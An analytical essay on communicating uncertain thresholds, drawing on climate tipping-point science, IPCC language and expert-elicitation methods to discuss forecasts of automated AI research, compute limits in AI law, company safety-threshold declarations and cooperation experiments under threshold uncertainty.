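If compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest run at the end of 2029 would use a little under 10^30 FLOP, so the three cases range from a severe limit on compute to almost none. An expert who answered 70–95% to the first part and 10–40% for 10^28 FLOP would have an overall range of 7–38% in that case. The organisers could ask a random half of the experts for levels of compute instead of probabilities, to see how much the format affects the answers.

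The trial is the weakest part, because a company may never want to send its researchers away for six months. If nobody runs it, the organisers could ask a panel to judge from other evidence, as LEAP does, but they would have to keep the probability of the event separate from the share of panelists who think it has happened. The fourth part would still produce scores after a year.

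## How to report uncertain thresholds and keep them apart from policy limits

Climate scientists use tools such as a fixed vocabulary, coloured diagrams and tables of ranges to explain the results of expert surveys and models to people who weren't involved. We can test how well each works for AI on the invented forecast in which automating AI research requires about 10^30 effective FLOP. After excluding the levels that developers have already reached, the forecast gives a 72% chance of crossing the threshold within five years if effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, and 36% if it grows half as fast.

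### Words for likelihood and confidence

The IPCC gives each of its likelihood terms a fixed range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, rates the evidence behind a finding.

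In these terms, if compute keeps growing, AI is "likely" to automate AI research within five years, with low confidence. Stating the confidence level is useful because 72% alone could be based on a century of data or on a guess. But the likelihood terms are too coarse for some decisions. If a policy cut the risk from 65% to 36%, the risk would still be described as "about as likely as not". Forecasters can avoid this by giving the number beside the term.

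The IPCC's guidance also reserves likelihood terms mainly for findings in which authors have high or very high confidence. AI forecasters who followed it strictly would report low confidence and no probability. That would be honest but not much help to a government that has to decide anyway. A lower and an upper probability, such as 20–85%, would be more useful.

### Burning embers

A "burning embers" diagram is a set of bars plotted against global temperature on the vertical axis. Each bar goes from white through yellow and red to purple as a particular risk grows. In *Burning Embers*, Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues trace the design to the IPCC's 2001 report. The diagram's designers left out green because it might suggest safety, and blurred the boundaries between colours because they didn't know exactly where the risk changed.

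By the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, white meant that there were no impacts scientists could both detect and attribute to climate change. Yellow meant that there were impacts they could detect and attribute with at least medium confidence, and red meant a risk of severe and widespread harm. The report also introduced a confidence level for each change of colour.

The colours depend heavily on judgement. In 2001 the authors agreed on them in meetings and kept no systematic record of how they did so. Only two of the 19 people who wrote the corresponding chapter in the next assessment had worked on the 2001 chapter, and that assessment's summary for policymakers had no updated diagram. Zommers and colleagues recommend structured expert elicitation for this reason, and two IPCC special reports in 2019 took steps towards it.

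An ember for automated AI research could run along a scale of effective compute. It might turn yellow where AI measurably speeds up research, and red where AI improves itself faster than people can check the results. In the invented forecast, 90% of the probability for full automation lies between about 3 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^34 FLOP. If red began with full automation, the transition from yellow to red would span almost seven orders of magnitude, possibly most of the bar.

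A burning-ember diagram would show that harm can start before AI crosses the threshold, which a single probability doesn't show. But a reader couldn't tell whether a long color transition meant that the danger grows gradually or that it jumps at an unknown point.

Climate embers also depend on how exposed and vulnerable people are, and the same warming does less harm if it comes slowly enough for them to adapt. Anyone drawing an AI ember would have to state their assumptions about safeguards and the speed of AI progress. Reaching 10^30 FLOP in 2029 with weak security should probably get a darker colour than reaching it in 2045 with good security.

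### Threshold tables

A table is more useful to someone who wants to calculate with the result. The 2022 assessment of tipping elements did not define its minimum, best estimate and maximum as percentiles, which left each user to choose an interpretation. An AI table can easily avoid this problem, but it needs some entries that a table of temperatures can omit:

| Entry | Greenland ice sheet (2022) | Automated AI research (invented) |
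|---|---|---|
| Low, central and high values | 0.8, 1.5 and 3.0 °C | 3 × 10^27, 2 × 10^30 and 2 × 10^34 effective FLOP |
| Meaning of the values | Minimum, best estimate, maximum | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles |
| Confidence in the threshold | High | Low |
| Chance that any amount is enough | Not given | 90% |
| Baseline for measurement | Pre-industrial temperature | Training methods of December 2026 |

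The percentiles in the AI column apply only if some amount of compute is enough. If the chance of that is 90%, the probability that the median, 2 × 10^30 FLOP, is enough is 45%, not 50%.

A table hides disagreement between experts, and people can easily quote its central column without the columns on either side. Publishing one will probably lead to headlines such as "AI research will be automated at 2 × 10^30 FLOP".

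### The case against the term "tipping point"

Kopp and colleagues argue that the name "tipping point" is misleading. They object that "point" sounds precise. The 2022 range for the AMOC runs from 1.4 to 8.0 °C, and in some models the current sometimes collapses and sometimes survives under identical emissions. The term also suggests that a change is abrupt, irreversible and self-amplifying all at once. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible and self-amplifying, but it isn't abrupt on a human timescale. They would prefer that scientists name the specific traits they mean.

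Researchers who adopted the term "tipping point" in the 2000s wanted to convey urgency, but Kopp and colleagues also doubt that it makes people act. They argue that people respond best to threats that seem certain and close. They cite a survey in which the British public knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and was more doubtful that society could respond to them effectively.

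Kopp and colleagues cite an experiment in which one group received information about gradual climate change, another received information about tipping points, and a third received no information. The two informed groups did not differ significantly in whether they thought people could control climate change. This is weak support for the critique, because information about tipping points didn't motivate people more than information about gradual change, but didn't make them feel more helpless either. Kopp and colleagues acknowledge that few studies address this question and present several of their claims as hypotheses to test.

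They also argue that governments often change policy after a visible disaster, but that a tipping point may pass without anyone noticing. New York, for example, put a lot of money into climate adaptation after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. But Robert Kopp told Grist that nobody will ever announce that today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing.

Another complaint is that the IPCC's phrase "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" includes outcomes whose likelihood nobody knows well. A low likelihood might be 1–3%, while an unknown one might be anywhere from 1% to 60%. Someone who hears "low likelihood" in both cases will worry too little about the second. Kopp and colleagues propose "unknown-likelihood, high-impact" for such cases, or "potential surprises" when speaking to the public. The distinction matters for AI too, because experts who can't rule out a catastrophe don't necessarily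 think it's improbable.

People mistake 1.5 °C for a physical threshold. Interviews and surveys in 2017 found that participants in international climate negotiations often confused temperature targets with tipping points. News reports and even scientific papers refer to "the 1.5 °C tipping point". If the world passes 1.5 °C and nothing dramatic happens, some people may stop believing scientists' warnings. Others may conclude that it is too late to do anything, or call for risky emergency measures to stay just below 1.5 °C.

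Tim Lenton, who led the 2008 paper on tipping elements, told Grist that the critique misrepresents his and his colleagues' efforts to clarify the term. He said that tipping points are real, that the critique might lead readers to think they aren't, and that in his experience the idea helps people understand climate risk. The Global Tipping Points Report's separate ratings for whether a system can tip address part of the complaint about precision. They don't help much with the confusion over 1.5 °C, for which Kopp and colleagues have the best evidence.

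Dropping the term wouldn't prevent all of these mistakes, because "capability threshold" sounds just as exact. AI forecasters would need to give a range whatever term they used.

### How 51% became a 50% chance

In April 2026, news reports about the AMOC confused how much the current is likely to weaken with how likely it is to collapse. David Armstrong McKay's *News Explainer* on climatetippingpoints.info reconstructs how this happened.

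Portmann and colleagues tried to narrow the range of model projections of AMOC weakening by giving more weight to models that match ocean observations. Under intermediate emissions, the projected weakening by 2100 changed from 32 ± 37% to 51 ± 8%. Scientists generally define an AMOC collapse as a weakening of about 80%, which is above both ranges. The projections stopped at 2100, and the researchers did not estimate the chance of a collapse.

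The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf separately told reporters that he put the chance of an AMOC shutdown at more than 50%. His judgement drew on other research, including a 2025 study that followed some models beyond 2100. That study estimated that the AMOC would eventually shut down in 37% of models under intermediate emissions and 70% under high emissions.

| Number | What it measures |
|---|---|
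| 51% | Average loss of strength by 2100 under intermediate emissions |
| 37% | Share of models in which the current eventually shuts down under those emissions |
| More than 50% | One scientist's judgement of the chance of a shutdown |

Channel 4 News reported that scientists put the chance of a "catastrophic slowdown" by the end of the century at over 50%. The Independent called a collapse "almost inevitable" in a summary. The Guardian's report was broadly accurate, and CNN correctly said the current was on course to slow by more than half.

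Some reports also treated a collapse and a tipping point as the same thing. In many models the current weakens steadily as the world warms, and it could lose 80% of its strength without tipping.

The researchers could have made the mistake less likely by writing that the current would lose "about half its strength" and adding that they had not estimated the chance of a collapse. Readers can easily confuse a percentage that measures the size of a change with one that measures its probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's mistaken "23% chance" of rapid AI progress came from a similar mix-up.

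### A year that readers took for a prediction

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The forecasters later clarified on its website that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence and that their medians were somewhat later.

The difference can be large when a distribution has a long tail. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 gives these probabilities:

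| Year of arrival | Probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 5% |
| 2026 | 12% | 17% |
| 2027 | 18% | 35% |
| 2028 | 14% | 49% |
| 2029 | 10% | 59% |
| Later or never | 41% | 100% |

The forecast's mode is 2027, but its median is 2029, and there is a 65% chance that the technology doesn't arrive by the end of 2027. If it doesn't, that is consistent with the forecast, but a reader who took the mode for a prediction will think the forecaster was wrong, much as people may think climate scientists were wrong if nothing obvious happens when warming reaches 1.5 °C.

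A median can also mislead when reported alone. Lifland's August median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, but his 90th percentile was October 2070. "Lifland predicts 2030" leaves out how uncertain he is. A report could instead say that he gives even odds of it arriving by the start of 2030 and a one-in-ten chance of it taking more than 40 years.

### Temperature targets and compute limits

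The Paris Agreement's 1.5 °C is a policy limit. Governments chose it partly because of economic harm and the danger to vulnerable countries, and no known threshold lies exactly there. On the lognormal curve for Greenland, warming from 1.49 to 1.51 °C adds only about 1.3 percentage points to the chance of having crossed the ice sheet's threshold. Kopp and colleagues still consider the limit useful because every fraction of a degree adds risk and a precise target gives governments something to aim for.

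Laws on AI use compute in a similar way. These are the main limits that lawmakers and governments have adopted or proposed:

| Measure | Limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force, with enforcement powers since August |
| President Biden's 2023 executive order | 10^26 | Revoked by President Trump in January 2025 |
| California's Senate Bill 1047 | 10^26 | Vetoed in 2024 |
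| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Commerce Department announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 | In force |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the EU amended the Act this year and that the Act will take full effect in 2028. But since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

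In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious federal bills, all of which would let the government block dangerous models.

American politicians are also arguing about where to set the compute threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed federal cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. He said the cutoff was about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models and could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

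A fixed compute limit also becomes less suitable as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to reach the same ability. A model that would once have exceeded a limit of 10^26 FLOP could fall below it and be just as dangerous, so lawmakers need a way to update the limit.

Governments want warming to stay below the 1.5 °C limit, but they expect companies to exceed the 10^25 FLOP limit and take on extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting incidents. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a compute limit only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, because compute is an imprecise guide to danger. But regulators can measure compute and estimate it before training begins, which they can't do with most capabilities. A compute limit can work well as a filter even if no capability threshold lies near it.

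Lawmakers also have to say which compute counts toward a limit. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run. The EU counts all compute meant to improve the model before release, including compute used for fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. A model could therefore exceed 10^25 FLOP by the EU's count even if its final pretraining run used less.

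### Getting from a distribution to a limit

A threshold distribution can inform a policy limit without determining it. Policymakers also have to decide how much risk they will accept. If $p$ is the highest acceptable chance of crossing and $G$ is the cumulative curve, the limit is the level $x$ at which

$$G(x) = p$$

In the invented AI forecast, a government that accepts a 10% chance of automating AI research would set the limit at about 8.5 × 10^27 effective FLOP, and one that accepts only 1% would set it at about 1.3 × 10^27. Both governments use the same forecast and differ only in how much risk they accept. For Greenland, accepting a 10% chance of crossing the threshold would mean a limit of 0.9 °C of warming, which the world has already passed.

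Publishing $p$ alongside the limit would make this choice visible. If scientists later revised their estimate of the threshold, people could see how far the limit should move. They could also see when a government had changed the limit because it had become willing to take more risk.

Policymakers may have good reasons to choose a different number from the one this rule gives. A round number is easier to negotiate, and they also have to weigh the benefits of more AI or the cost of cutting emissions. The limit is then a bargain, so forecasters should not use it as evidence about the climate or AI when they estimate a threshold distribution.

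### A forecast with a known limit

When the limit is known, forecasters no longer need a threshold distribution. The crossing formula reduces to the chance that the path exceeds a fixed number $L$:

$$P(\text{crossed by } t) = P(X(t) \ge L)$$

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many models companies will release above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

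They began with the total compute available for AI. Historical data on training showed it growing 6.3-fold a year, but another forecast put future growth at 3.4-fold. They gave the slower figure three times as much weight, for a weighted average of 4.1-fold. They then assumed that companies would use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

The next step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. They assumed that the largest model each year would use between 5% and 50% of it. In past data, models in each size class received roughly ten times as much compute in total as models a tenth of their size, so they assumed that this would continue. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities:

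| Limit | Models by end of 2026 (90% interval) | Models by end of 2028 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The intervals are fairly wide, but all of this uncertainty is about the path, because the 10^25 limit is known. Anyone with the companies' training records could check the forecast.

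As a test, Kumar and Manning used their method to reproduce the number of models above several limits from 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the years they tested. The database also includes only notable models, so the true counts could be higher, especially for small models.

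The growing numbers are a problem for regulators, who may not have the staff to examine 165 models. Kumar and Manning also considered a limit that moves with the frontier and covers any model within one order of magnitude of the largest so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year, which is much easier to plan for. But a model could stop being covered because someone had trained a bigger one, even though it was as dangerous as before.

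A count of models above a policy limit also does not measure how many of them can automate AI research or design a weapon. Anyone who needs that number still has to forecast an uncertain threshold.

### How companies declare a threshold reached

AI companies set capability thresholds in their safety policies and decide for themselves whether each new model has reached them. A company usually describes a dangerous ability, tests the model for it, and adds safeguards if the model has or might have it.

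Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend starting with the amount of harm society will accept. American aviation rules, for instance, allow no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An AI company could use a similar limit to work out which capabilities would make a model too risky without more safeguards. Koessler and colleagues would still base most decisions on capabilities, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable.

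Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much judgement a declaration can involve. One of the company's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The model did so well on most of the company's automated tests that they could no longer rule out this ability. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

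All sixteen people might have answered no even if each thought there was a 20% chance, so their answers don't show that the probability is zero. Asking them for a lower and an upper probability would have given readers more information, and asking people outside the company would have reduced the worry about employees' interests.

A company shouldn't wait to add safeguards until a model has probably reached a dangerous threshold. Suppose extra safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $1 billion in expected harm if the model has reached the threshold. They are worth buying if the probability that it has is above 5%. A company that reports only "not reached" could put the probability at 1%, or it could put it at 40% and act only above 50%. Companies should publish both their estimate and the probability at which they act.

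### Games with a hidden threshold

People might cooperate more readily to stay below a threshold if they knew exactly where it was. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Germany, who played a game in groups of ten for real money. The instructions didn't mention climate change.

Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, each player lost about €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but the pledges were not binding.

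| What players knew | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold, but it didn't suffer when they were uncertain about the size of the loss. Players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more than players who knew it, but then contributed about half of what they had pledged.

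The incentives explain why. A player who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €1 and loses €0.05, so she gains €0.95. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the group has 150 chips, that missing chip costs her €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the missing chip raises her chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which costs her €0.15 on average. Under that uncertainty, she and every other player do better by not buying the chip. But the added risk from each missing chip costs the ten players €1.50 on average, more than the €1 saved, so the group should buy all 200.

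This reasoning also gives the point at which cooperation should break down. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width $R$, each missing chip costs a player $15/R$ on average. Buying the chip pays as long as

$$\frac{15}{R} \ge 0.95, \quad \text{or} \quad R \le 15.8$$

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with narrower ranges:

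| Range of the threshold | Average cost to a player of one missing chip | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 groups certain to avoid the loss, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | No group avoided the loss |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | No group avoided the loss |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | One group reduced the chance of loss by 7 percentage points |

Cooperation broke down just where the theory predicted. The results for the known threshold and the 100–200 range match those in the 2012 paper, so they may come from the same sessions and shouldn't count as a separate confirmation.

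Later experiments are more encouraging. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had groups of five play a ten-round game. Uncertainty about the threshold did not significantly reduce players' contributions when the threshold averaged half of their total money. It did reduce them when the threshold averaged three-quarters. The effect of uncertainty therefore seems to depend on how much staying safe costs, as well as on the width of the range of possible thresholds.

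Some groups also got a surprise warning halfway through that the threshold was higher than expected and lay within a narrower range, so players had to contribute more. These groups then gave more than groups that had no warning, but not significantly more than groups that had faced a high, uncertain threshold from the beginning. An early warning may come too late if people have spent the first half of the game preparing for an easier problem.

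*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that even an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold. This is some evidence against the view of Kopp and colleagues that talking about tipping points doesn't help, but the participants were students playing for a few euros, and governments negotiating over energy may behave very differently.

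### What the games imply for agreed AI limits

The range of plausible AI thresholds covers many orders of magnitude, so fear of crossing one probably won't be enough to sustain an agreement. A company that trains a slightly larger model gets all the profit from it and raises the chance of disaster only a little.

An agreed limit, such as a maximum for training compute or for the perplexity measure that OpenAI has proposed, would be a known number. Players in the game stopped at 150 chips because the loss at that point was certain, but exceeding a negotiated limit has no automatic consequence. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that in 2009 governments named 2 °C as the limit for warming, then offered emissions cuts too small to meet it.

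They suggest that treaties create the missing consequence. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so joining became better than free riding. In the game with a range of 100–200, if everyone else buys 20 chips, a player can gain most by buying only the ten cheap ones. She saves €10 and loses €2 in payments and added risk, for a net gain of €8. A guaranteed fine of more than €8 would make this choice unprofitable, even if nobody learned anything new about the threshold.

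The EU's power to keep a model off its market could have this effect if companies need European customers. A fine of 3% of annual turnover may be too small. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, it would be €600 million, which might be less than the profit from releasing the best model a few months before competitors.

The size of the disaster also matters. If players stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the theory predicts that they would cooperate for any range up to about 158 chips wide, which includes the range of 100–200. People who think advanced AI could kill everyone might therefore keep to a limit even when the threshold is very uncertain, while people who expect a recoverable accident might not. These experiments didn't include players who disagreed about the stakes.

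Unlike the players in the game, who could only lose by crossing the threshold, AI companies could also profit from it. A model that automates AI research could earn its developer a lot of money. This makes free riding more tempting than in the game, so a penalty would have to be larger to offset it.

Voluntary promises look especially weak. When players in the 2014 paper knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, just 18% bought as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 98% when they knew the exact threshold. In the game, everyone saw the final contributions, but outsiders usually can't see how much compute a company has used. An AI agreement would need inspectors with access to training records before any penalty could work.
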